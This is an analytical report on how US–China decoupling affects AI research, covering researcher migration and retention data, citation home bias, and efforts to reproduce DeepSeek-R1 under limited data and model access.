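These figures cover all of science, not just AI. They are also too early to measure the full effect, because many papers from 2023 report work that began before the invasion, and CERN had not yet cut its ties with Russia. Even with later data, a simple before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of losing partners from the other effects of the war and sanctions. So far, the Russian evidence shows that a country can redirect some of its collaboration to new partners, but not whether the research is as good.

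### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers post preprints, so nobody has to wait 500 days for a published paper. That removes one cause of the wartime loss, but cancelled meetings and broken personal contacts remain. Iaria and colleagues' estimate combines these with late journals and does not show how much each contributed. They argue that the main difficulty today is recognising frontier research among millions of papers, a skill that is hard to learn without guidance from leading scientists. Open code helps others use a result, but it doesn't help them choose which result to build on.

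Preprints don't help researchers learn methods that companies keep secret. A researcher abroad may wait as long for those methods as Harvard did for its German journals, but a researcher at a rival company in the same city may wait just as long, so reopening borders would not solve that problem.

The United States and China also depend less on each other than American biochemists did on Germany. Both produce a great deal of frontier AI research, so most of their researchers are closer to the position of the American biologists. In 1914, the fields most at risk were those with little frontier research at home. Italian physics was among the most exposed, and the estimate implies that Italian physicists published 55% fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on frontier research from home. A small country today would risk a comparable loss only if it had to give up nearly all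 contact with one of the two leaders, and most current restrictions stop well short of that. Aghion and colleagues, who studied Chinese researchers after 2018, call the wartime case a very different setting.

The effects of migration on AI depend on whether the newcomers join companies or universities. Companies can create jobs for them as long as investors keep funding the companies, so the chemists may be the better comparison for industry. University posts are scarcer, and new researchers must also share a fixed computing budget, a constraint that mathematicians rarely face.

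Larger teams and greater computing needs could make some losses worse than in 1914. A chemist who stopped receiving German journals could keep working in his own lab, but an AI researcher who loses a foreign partner may also lose access to the computing cluster they relied on. Ganguli and MacGarvie expect large-scale AI research to need bigger and more international teams. The United States and China can staff such teams at home more easily than smaller countries can, but the teams also need equipment. Soviet mathematicians excelled in several subjects that needed little equipment, while limited funding for equipment held their country back in computer science.

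## How do restrictions change where AI researchers study and work?

By 2025 China employed more of the leading AI researchers than the United States did, reversing the order of 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie's China centre published the study in September 2026. They looked up where researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 had studied and where they worked. Their sample of 10,280 people (InfoCom's figure) covered about 40% of the conference's authors. China employed 41% of the sample and the United States 34%, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

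The same study found that American AI research had not become less reliant on people from China. Among authors working in the United States, the share with a first degree from a Chinese university, whatever their nationality, rose by 4 percentage points.

Both findings can hold because China now educates many more of the authors. The table works this out from the study's percentages.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
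|---|---|---|
| Chinese-educated authors, per 100 authors | 46 | 57 |
| Chinese-educated authors working in China | 26 | 39 |
| Chinese-educated authors working elsewhere | 20 | 18 |
| All authors working in the United States | 46 | 34 |
| Approximate number of authors at the conference | 12,500 | 25,700 |

Out of every 100 authors, the number of Chinese-educated researchers working abroad fell by about a tenth, while the total number working in the United States fell by about a quarter. If the United States still employed roughly the same proportion of the Chinese-educated researchers abroad, they must have become a larger share of the researchers working there.

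The conference roughly doubled in size, and the number of authors grew in both countries. On these figures, authors working in the United States increased from about 5,700 to 8,700, and those in China from about 3,400 to 10,500. The American share fell because China grew faster, and there is no sign in these data that the American research workforce shrank.

### What the conference data can distort

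The 2022 figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, and are much less precise than the new ones. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors, which is also the basis for the table's estimate of 12,500 authors. MacroPolo put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, and somewhat higher for subgroups such as foreign researchers in the United States. The 4-point rise in the Chinese-educated share could therefore be due to chance, although a large fall is unlikely.

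Even the 2022 baseline is in some doubt. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives MacroPolo's shares for that year as 42% for the United States and 28% for China. On those figures, the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12, a drop barely outside the margin of error. China's share rose by 13 or 14 points on either baseline.

The mix of researchers in the sample has also changed. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). In 2025 it accepted more than twice as many. A larger conference admits more people who are good but not exceptional. Every author also counts equally, from the head of the laboratory to a student who ran one experiment.

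The new study kept MacroPolo's method, which counts students in the country where they are studying. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. Many of the researchers the study counts in China have therefore not yet chosen where to work, and some will go abroad.

Corporate secrecy probably lowers the American share. Google led the study's ranking of institutions in 2022, and Peking University led it in 2025. Chinese universities did publish more, but as American companies become more secretive, researchers who never left the United States also drop out of the sample.

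City AM also reports a separate count by *The Economist*, in which half the presenters at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China and about 37% of top AI researchers worked there. This supports the general picture, but the count uses the same conference, so it has most of the same distortions.

The Carnegie study also found that for every 30 Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States, there was one American-educated researcher working in China. This ratio compares where researchers were working in 2025, though some had moved decades earlier. It also leaves out anyone who went abroad and came back. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then founded the AI company Moonshot AI in China. He counts as a Chinese-educated researcher working in China, just like a colleague who never left. IANS's *China struggles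 to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, a news agency report, wrongly presents the ratio as the number of people who moved in each direction.

### Leaving and arriving

China's gain could come from researchers leaving America or from students not going there at all. Sheehan and Zhuang tested the first possibility by tracking the 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

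Because the sample has only 100 people, the true figure for all such researchers could be several points higher or lower. But the sample's figure is close to the historical stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still in the host country after a given number of years, which Sheehan and Zhuang put at around 90% for Chinese researchers with American doctorates. Tensions since 2018 do not seem to have driven out large numbers of established AI researchers. Even a few departures can matter a great deal, though. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

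The larger change is among people earlier in their careers. In 2019, 37% of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors were studying or working at Chinese institutions. The Carnegie Endowment study puts the share at 57% for 2022 and 69% for 2025. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports from *The Economist*'s analysis that between 2019 and 2025 the share who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30% to 68%, and the share returning from abroad rose from 12% to 28%. The second increase does not necessarily contradict the ten returnees out of 100, because it covers Chinese researchers who had studied in any foreign country, including new graduates, who move more readily than tenured professors.

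Longer records suggest that it is normal for US-trained scientists to leave America, usually years after they graduate. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, linked people who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) between 1980 and 2019 to their later publications. About 10% were publishing from another country within five years and 25% within 15. Among graduates whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20% and 30% were publishing from another country within 15 years. These rates have been stable for decades, although the data end in 2024 and so cover a full 15 years only for people who graduated by 2009.

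These figures include American graduates, so they are not stay rates for foreigners, who earned a little over 40% of the doctorates. If everyone who left were foreign, more than half of the foreign graduates would have left within 15 years, which is hard to reconcile with a stay rate of 90%. But some of those who left were American, and Shvadron and colleagues counted only graduates with at least five later papers. This excludes graduates who joined American companies and stopped publishing, as many do in AI, so the real departure rate is probably lower than the published one.

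### What America keeps when a graduate leaves

Shvadron and colleagues also looked at which countries use the research of scientists who leave, by counting the patents that cite their papers and recording where each patent's owner was. American owners accounted for about 70% of patent citations to work the scientists published before leaving, and about 50% of citations to work they published afterwards. The share held by owners in the scientist's new country rose from roughly 2% to 10%.

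So the new country gains much less than one might fear, and the United States still uses the research more than any other country. But the United States also accounts for about 50% of patent citations to foreign science in general. Once a graduate has moved, American companies use their new research about as much as other foreign research. The remaining benefit comes from the size of American industry and would exist even if the United States had never trained the graduate.

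The finding covers science as a whole, and patents are a weak guide to AI, where companies can use a published method without patenting anything. Patents also don't show who learned unpublished techniques from the graduate. American engineers can still read Yang's papers, but Moonshot AI benefits from his judgement about what to try next. In this case, some of the benefit has returned to the United States, because many American start-ups build on the company's open models, as Sheehan and Zhuang note.

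Relatively few of the graduates who leave go to China. Among people who graduated between 2015 and 2019 and left within five years, about half went to Asia, and 40% of those who went to East and South Asia went to China. Roughly a fifth of those who left therefore went to China, or about 2% of all graduates in the sample.

### Fewer doctoral students

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best causal evidence on arrivals. This working paper, which also found no loss of output among Chinese scientists who had relied on American research, covers all of STEM up to 2019 and gives no separate result for AI.

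To study students, Flynn and colleagues used public CVs from ORCID, a website where academics list their degrees and jobs. They found 129,223 people who began doctorates anywhere in the world between 2008 and 2019, and inferred from names which of them were ethnically Chinese. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes changed for these students and for everyone else in the sample starting in 2016, adjusting for field, year and the country of each student's previous degree.

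Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, relative to other students. Flynn and colleagues describe this as a 15% fall, because 24% of all students in the sample enrolled there. The fall was 5.7 percentage points among ethnically Chinese students from the top tenth of universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate very roughly that 5,760 Chinese nationals who would have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not.

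In a separate sample of 50,890 graduates of American universities, the probability that an ethnically Chinese graduate would take a first job in the United States fell by 3.6 percentage points, or 4% of the average. Suppose that 100 ethnically Chinese students would once have enrolled and 85 of them would have taken American jobs. If enrolment falls by 15% and the share who stay falls by 4%, about 69 take American jobs, and most of that drop comes from lower enrolment.

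Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States were also affected. Flynn and colleagues matched 45,177 of them with 228,139 other researchers who had similar careers and publication records. From 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8% fewer papers than expected, and about 11% fewer in American journals. They also stopped publishing altogether at a 10% higher rate, which Flynn and colleagues estimate amounts to about 1,860 additional researchers. Some of them may have stayed in the country and joined companies that publish little.

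The estimate may be too large because universities admit limited numbers of doctoral students, so a place that a Chinese applicant gives up may go to someone in the comparison group. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in Indian enrolment, which eases this concern, but students from other countries could have filled the places.

The timing also fits their explanation poorly. They argue that hostility to China, which grew during the 2016 presidential campaign, put students off. But enrolment started to fall in 2016, and most students who began that autumn had applied the previous winter and accepted a place by the spring, before Donald Trump won his party's nomination. The campaign may have influenced some of their decisions, but it explains the continuing decline in 2017 and later much better than it explains the start.

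### Push and pull

The formal American measures described earlier, such as the China Initiative and the student visa limits, mostly date from 2018 or later. Flynn and colleagues therefore argue that fear kept students away before the rules did, and several of their tests support this. Enrolment also fell, though by less, among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, whom rules aimed at Chinese institutions would rarely affect. There was a clear drop in enrolment in Republican-leaning states and none in Democratic-leaning ones. At a university in a Republican-leaning state, applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third relative to other applications, before any admissions tutor or visa officer could have turned them down, while at one in a Democratic-leaning state they did not fall. Only these two universities supplied usable data, so this comparison is weaker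 evidence.

The fear is widespread. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and published the results in 2023. Flynn and colleagues report that 72% of them did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. In another survey, from 2021, about 51% of Chinese scientists feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12% of other scientists.

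These survey figures on researchers considering a move are poor forecasts of departures. Only 13 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 AI researchers left American institutions in six years. Scientists may often think about leaving but stay because they have a mortgage, children at school and a laboratory full of equipment. People who feel threatened may also be more likely to respond to such surveys. The figures are better evidence of how a professor might answer a promising student in Shanghai who asks whether to apply.

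Sheehan and Zhuang describe students who could not be sure of finishing their degrees because visa renewals took so long, and customs officers who searched researchers' phones and laptops. Getting home has also become harder, because as of December 2025 daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number.

Meanwhile, China has become a much more attractive place to do AI research. In an interview reported by InfoCom, Ma said pay there had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI offer work on large models, which hardly any Chinese employer could offer ten years ago. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou running stands at NeurIPS to recruit Chinese researchers who might return. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA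 that about 30% of the AI researchers he knew went back to China.

Where the missing students went suggests that political tension was the main reason they stayed away in the early years. If better opportunities in China had been the main cause, more Chinese students should have taken doctorates there, but Flynn and colleagues found no such increase up to 2019. They did find more ethnically Chinese students enrolling in other English-speaking countries, which have similar attractions and had less political tension.

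The pull of work in China has probably become more important for AI researchers since 2019. The Carnegie study attributes the higher share of Chinese-educated researchers in China to both easier hiring there and tighter American visas. It does not estimate how much each contributes, and its data cannot separate them because Chinese salaries, Chinese funding and American restrictions all increased in the same years. Some of the push away from the United States may affect foreigners in general, since the share of Indian-educated researchers who work there also fell. Indian researchers have faced American immigration rules but not the suspicion aimed at China.

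American restrictions and Chinese opportunities also reinforce each other. In 2015, a student who could not get an American visa had few good places to go for research on large neural networks. Today, a student in the same position can join a leading group in Beijing, so the same visa rule deprives the United States of more talent and harms the student less. Each strong student who stays in China also makes its laboratories more attractive to others.

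DeepSeek shows how far a company can rely on people trained at home. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned home, but this is weak evidence about American-trained researchers in general, because the sample includes only people who worked for a Chinese company and omits anyone who stayed at a company like Google.

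### China's own travel limits

China has told leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and it has powers to stop some people from leaving the country. Researchers who cannot travel lose the informal contacts abroad that lead to joint projects and job offers. Their employers may gain, since a researcher with no foreign offers has less power to ask for higher pay. If the restrictions also prevent a researcher from spending a year at a foreign laboratory, colleagues in China miss out on what the researcher would have learned there.

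The limits could also deter the people China most wants to recruit. A Chinese professor in California who is considering a post in Hangzhou has to ask whether she could leave China again to visit her children or take another job. Foreign researchers may worry too, even if the rules do not apply to them, because their Chinese colleagues would be less free to travel with them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants. The results so far are small. Judging by the Carnegie percentages, over 95% of the sampled researchers working in China took their first degrees there, while about two-thirds of those in the United States took theirs in another country.

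Nobody has measured how many people the travel limits have kept from moving in either direction. The limits probably explain little of the rise to 69%, because the known cases involve prominent researchers and executives, and most conference authors are neither. But if the limits spread to ordinary researchers, a high retention rate would be harder to interpret, because it would include people who wanted to leave but couldn't.

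### Why the effects appear years later

Changes in where students enrol alter a country's research workforce slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 Chinese students start American doctorates every year, each degree takes five years, and 80 of each class then work in the United States for 20 years. These graduates make up a workforce of 1,600 people. Then suppose a new visa rule cuts each entering class to 85.

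| Invented example | Students enrolled | Graduates working in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 500 | 1,600 |
| First smaller class has enrolled | 485 | 1,600 |
| Five smaller classes have enrolled | 425 | 1,600 |
| Five smaller classes have graduated | 425 | 1,540 |

The workforce does not change until the first smaller class graduates. Nine years after that class enrolled, the workforce is only 4% smaller, even though every new class has been 15% smaller. It would fall by the full 15% only once the last of the larger classes had retired. A government that judged the rule by the number of researchers in the country could conclude for most of a decade that the rule had done no harm. If it then restored the old intake, the workforce would take just as long to recover.

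The lag applies to the Carnegie results. A fifth-year doctoral student with a paper at NeurIPS 2025 probably chose an American university in early 2020, and a senior researcher may have arrived in 2005. As IANS notes, many people in the sample decided to study or work in America before the recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts. The 4-point rise in the Chinese-educated share therefore mostly reflects older choices, and the share could keep rising for a while after fewer new students start arriving.

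The effects of restrictions should appear first in applications, visas and first-year enrolment. No estimates exist yet of how the measures of 2025 and 2026 have changed these for AI doctorates. The effect could be large, because foreign students earned nearly 60% of American AI-related doctorates in the last decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026), a policy centre at the University of Virginia. That is well above the foreign share in STEM as a whole, so a general fall in foreign enrolment would affect AI departments more than most.

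Companies would notice the fall too, though later than universities. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed at American institutions, 41 now work for companies. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) mentions a leaked list according to which half the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The list is unverified, but even a much smaller proportion would mean the laboratory depends on students American universities admitted years ago. Ma, whose *Washington Post* article 凤凰网 summarises, wants the United States to revoke the 2020 proclamation that keeps out some Chinese graduate students.

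Americans could take the places that foreign students leave, but only with more money for schools, doctoral grants and research posts. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) finds limited evidence of investment on the scale needed. Without that investment, a department with fewer Chinese students is likely to have fewer students in total, or weaker ones.

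### Who gains

Other English-speaking countries gained from the early decline. Flynn and colleagues found that the probability of an ethnically Chinese student enrolling in one of these countries rose by 2.2 percentage points after 2016, which would offset more than half of the American loss of 3.5 points. Britain accounted for 0.9 points of the rise. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became slightly more likely to take their first jobs in these countries.

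This does not seem to have made Britain or the rest of Europe a stronger centre for AI. In the Carnegie Endowment study, Europe was a slightly more attractive place to work in 2025 than in 2022, but only 60% of European-educated researchers worked there. Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the list of top institutions. A country that attracts more students can still lose them to better-paid jobs elsewhere when they graduate.

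Singapore is the country most likely to have benefited from decoupling in AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th among institutions, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Singapore has close links to both China and the United States, so a Chinese researcher who moves there can keep working with colleagues in both countries. Decoupling plausibly contributed to the rise, but the study does not show how many of Singapore's new researchers would otherwise have gone to America.

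South Korea now keeps 77% of the researchers it educates, the second-highest rate after the United States at 89%, and KAIST, its leading science university, has risen to third place for producing top AI researchers. These researchers are mainly Koreans who stay at home, and there is no sign that American limits on China caused the gains.

China keeps researchers it would otherwise have had to win back from abroad, though some will be less well trained than if they had spent five years in a leading American group. The students themselves bear much of that loss. A young researcher who gives up a place at Carnegie Mellon for one in Beijing may eventually earn just as much, but has fewer foreign colleagues to ask for help when a project goes wrong.

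## Can researchers still use and reproduce each other's results?

American and Chinese AI researchers can still read almost all of each other's published work, and anyone with enough computing power can run the models that Chinese companies release. Checking how a company made its model is much harder, because most companies keep their training data and much of their code private. The makers of the leading American models often don't allow researchers in China to use them.

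### Reading, using, rerunning and replicating

Suppose a team in California reports that a new training method makes a language model better at mathematics. Whether a team in Hangzhou can use or reproduce that result depends on what it can obtain.

| What the Hangzhou team does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Reads the result | The paper |
| Uses the result | The model's weights and computers to run them, or access to the model as a commercial service |
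| Reruns the experiment | The original code, data and settings, and enough computing power |
| Replicates it independently | A detailed description, its own code and data, enough computing power, and often help from the original team |

Rerunning an experiment is a weaker test than replicating it. If the original team accidentally trained its model on some of the test questions, anyone who reruns its code on its data will get the same inflated score. A second team that rebuilds the method with its own data would probably find a smaller improvement or none. But if the second team can't reproduce the original result, it may need the original team's help to find out whether the method or its own work is at fault.

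Many AI papers leave out something needed to reproduce their results, even for researchers in the same country. NeurIPS encourages researchers to release code but doesn't let reviewers reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless it is central to the contribution. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), a paper on one component of language models, uses public training data and a public starting model, but its anonymous submission did not include the code for the new method. Readers in any country would have to rewrite that code from the description.

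### Who cites whom

Citations are a rough guide to whether researchers read and use foreign work. In a study of science and engineering as a whole, Flynn and colleagues report that scientists in China cited American research less as tensions rose, while American citations of Chinese work did not change on average.

American citations of Chinese work were already low, at least in chemistry. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found that Chinese chemistry papers received only half as many citations from the United States as papers from other countries, and 28% fewer after adjusting for quality. Only Chinese chemists with unusually deep networks in the United States made up part of the shortfall. American chemists could get these papers through a library, so access alone did not ensure that they used them.

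Gallo and colleagues found that AI papers from the United States and China cited each other less than a null model predicted, and that the gap widened between 2000 and 2021, even though the actual number of citations rose throughout. As with joint papers, the gap had opened long before the restrictions of 2018.

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025), a later paper by the three economists behind the chemistry study, measures how much each country cites itself. It covers 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, across 20 fields of science, engineering and medicine. The economists traced about 202 million citations to these articles and divided the credit for each paper among countries according to its authors' addresses.

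A large country will receive many citations from its own researchers simply because it has so many of them. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, a country that writes 15% of the world's papers should supply about 15% of the citations to any country's work, including its own. Qiu and colleagues define home bias as the excess over that level:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

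| | Citations from home | Share of world publications (implied) | Home bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 |

China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, and distance and language did not explain it. China's bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and has grown steadily since, while other countries' home bias has stayed fairly stable. Decoupling may have added to China's bias recently but cannot have caused most of it.

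Qiu and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this directly, that something in the Chinese research system encourages scientists to cite their compatriots. China is not unusually inward-looking in general, since its home bias in trade is among the lowest of the countries they compared. They point to earlier research suggesting that Chinese scientists cite colleagues and senior figures who may influence their grants and promotions. They also found that in countries with a strong home bias in citations, papers citing compatriots were less likely to be on a related topic than papers citing foreigners.

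They then recalculated the world ranking, counting only as many home citations as a country's size would predict. China received 16.9 million citations, second to the United States with 81 million. About 9.7 million of China's citations came from China itself, and the adjustment reduces these to about 2.5 million. China's total falls to roughly 9.8 million, which moves it to fourth place, behind Britain and Germany.

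This correction is probably too harsh on China. A country's home share also rises when foreigners neglect its work, and the chemistry study suggests that Americans neglect Chinese work. If every foreign country cited Chinese papers 28% less than they deserved, correcting for that would lower China's home share from 57% to about 49%. That would still be a very large home bias, but the ranking treats the whole excess as inflation. Many Chinese papers were also recent and had little time to gather citations by 2021. The study counts only citations to journal articles, which makes it a weaker guide to AI.

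### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that by September the model had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most of those users needed only the weights, because they wanted to use R1 and didn't need to know how to reproduce it.

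Researchers also wanted to check DeepSeek's main claim, which was that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, without human examples of reasoning to copy. DeepSeek describes the method in its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to each problem. A simple program checks whether each final answer is right and properly laid out, and gives it a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that beat the average for that problem. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is

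advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, a version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The company then built R1 itself in several stages, including training on written examples to make its reasoning easier to read.

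A team with enough computing power could try this method, but it could not repeat DeepSeek's own training, because DeepSeek did not publish the data. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, DeepSeek scored zeros on naming its main public datasets, its web crawler and its sources of licensed data. But it earned points for explaining which of its training data came from other models, and why. A contributor to an open-source software forum pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* that the code for filtering the data and training the model was also missing.

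The AI company Hugging Face set out to fill these gaps with *Open R1* (2025), a project with three steps. The first was to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The second was to reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero. The third was to turn a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text, into a reasoning model through several stages of further training. In May 2025, the project announced that it had completed the first step, after collecting 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and training a small model on them. It has not announced completing the other two.

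The small model did about as well as DeepSeek's version of the same size. Hugging Face also ran DeepSeek's version and got different scores from the ones DeepSeek had published.

| Test (% correct) | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model, run by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
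| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

Whether Hugging Face's model beat DeepSeek's on AIME depends on whose measurement of DeepSeek's model one uses. The competition has only 30 problems, so scores vary from run to run. DeepSeek had not said how many answers per problem it averaged for each test, so Hugging Face had to guess, even though it had the weights. Hugging Face's AIME scores for six of DeepSeek's distilled models differed from the published ones by 2 to 7 points.

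This first step did not test DeepSeek's main claim, because a small model that copies R1's solutions depends on R1 already being able to reason. Other teams tested the claim more directly by training models with similar reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 such models in its survey of attempts up to May 2025. Most of these teams started from versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and all used models far smaller than R1. They showed that the method works on other models, but not that it is enough to produce R1.

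Some of the scores may also be unreliable, because a model trained on data that contains test questions may remember some of the answers. Only two of the projects that trained models on written solutions reported checking their data properly for test questions. One of them found part of MATH-500 in several widely used datasets, including one from Hugging Face.

In these replications, teams in different countries used each other's work without formally collaborating. StepFun, a Chinese company, assembled 129,000 training problems. More than half came mainly from a dataset that Hugging Face had built with R1's help, so material from a Chinese model reached another Chinese team through Hugging Face within weeks. A ban on downloading Chinese models would have stopped much of this work, because the teams outside China relied on R1, Qwen or both.

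DeepSeek disclosed more information when it submitted its paper to the journal *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. The reviewers included Lewis Tunstall, who worked on machine learning at Hugging Face, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* reports that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the review. In reply to the reviewers, the company added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. In May, Zhang and colleagues had listed the training settings among the missing details, but the current version of DeepSeek's paper gives many of them. A direct exchange between the company and foreign scientists therefore gave other teams some of the information they needed and could not get from the weights alone.

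The reviewers could not settle every question about R1's origins. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained such answers. Tunstall told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' results suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's answers. Replication can show that a method is sufficient, but confirming what DeepSeek did would require the training data or a reliable record of it.

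Cost is another obstacle to full replication. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A well-funded university group might afford the R1 training, but few could afford to train the base model, so most have to start from weights that a company has given away.

### American models and users in China

Chinese researchers who want to check claims about the leading American models have far less access to them. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began to block requests from there to its API, which lets programs send questions to a model. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own limits to companies majority-owned from regions it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. These limits are commercial terms rather than laws against research, and the companies can revise them at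 short notice.

Suppose a Stanford paper measures how often a closed American model gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. A researcher in Hangzhou can read the paper but cannot rerun the study under these terms, even if the Stanford team publishes every question and all the code. Using an unauthorised reseller would break the rules, and she could not be sure which model she was testing. She could repeat the study on an open model, which would show whether the finding applies more widely but not whether the original measurement was right.

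Many studies also use closed models as tools. One team described in Zhang and colleagues' survey used an OpenAI model to decide which of R1's solutions were correct. The team kept 73% of the solutions, compared with 25% under a simpler rule. Anyone without access to that model would end up with a different dataset.

Some Chinese research still uses American models despite the geographic limits. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of problems in a dataset it released in 2025, after OpenAI had begun blocking requests from China. The survey does not explain how Tencent gained access. The company may have used a permitted route, such as a foreign office or a cloud provider, which a doctoral student at a provincial university is less likely to have.

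Closed models make replication difficult for Americans too. If a company changes or withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models, notes that OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4o's size, data or training. Researchers can switch off parts of DeepSeek's models and see what changes, but they can study GPT-4o only by asking it questions and analyzing the answers. Limits on access prevent most researchers in China from doing even that.

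This also harms the United States. American researchers can examine R1 in detail, but researchers in China, who write a large share of the world's AI papers, can do little to find errors in claims about American models.

### Would separation make replication rarer?

Neither the citation studies nor the R1 projects measured how often AI results replicate, so any effect of separation on that rate has to be inferred.

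Contact with the original team helps replication because papers leave things out. As an invented example, suppose a replication depends on three settings that the paper doesn't mention. A team that guesses each one correctly 80% of the time gets all three right in about 51% of attempts. If emailing the original researchers raises the figure to 95% for each setting, the team gets all three right in about 86% of attempts. Several small gaps in a paper can therefore add up to a failed replication. But a researcher who worries about how an official might view correspondence with a Chinese laboratory may guess the settings instead of emailing to ask.

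Separation could also make some replications more convincing. A rival team builds its own version, so it is less likely to repeat mistakes that former co-authors may share through common code and habits. It also has a strong incentive to report a failure. Many teams tried to replicate R1, partly because it came from an unexpected competitor.

For this reason, famous results will probably still attract enough replication attempts, even between countries on bad terms. The loss is more likely to affect ordinary papers, because few people will spend months reproducing them. A short reply from the original team can decide whether anyone tries.

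### Open weights instead of collaboration

Some people might conclude from R1 that formal collaboration is no longer necessary. Within months, dozens of researchers had used the model, tested its method and improved parts of it, and hardly any of them needed a joint grant or a visa. University collaboration would not have given them DeepSeek's training data, because the company kept it secret from everyone. For studying the most capable models, a company's decision to release the weights probably matters more than a professor's freedom to write a paper with a colleague abroad.

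But Chinese scientists who lost American co-authors after 2018 saw their best work suffer, even though they could still read American journals. The chemistry study also found that American chemists cited Chinese work more when its authors had strong American networks. Personal contacts help researchers notice published results, trust them and learn which parts are worth copying.

Relying on open weights is also risky because a few companies control the supply. DeepSeek or Alibaba could keep its next model private for commercial reasons, or the Chinese government could forbid the release. Researchers could still study copies of existing models such as DeepSeek's R1. But within a year or two those outside China would be studying an outdated model, and American academics would lose some of the most capable systems whose internal workings they can examine. If American companies stopped releasing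 open models and publishing methods, Chinese developers would lose material they use extensively. They could replace some of it at home, now that China has strong open models, but universities in smaller countries would have fewer alternatives.

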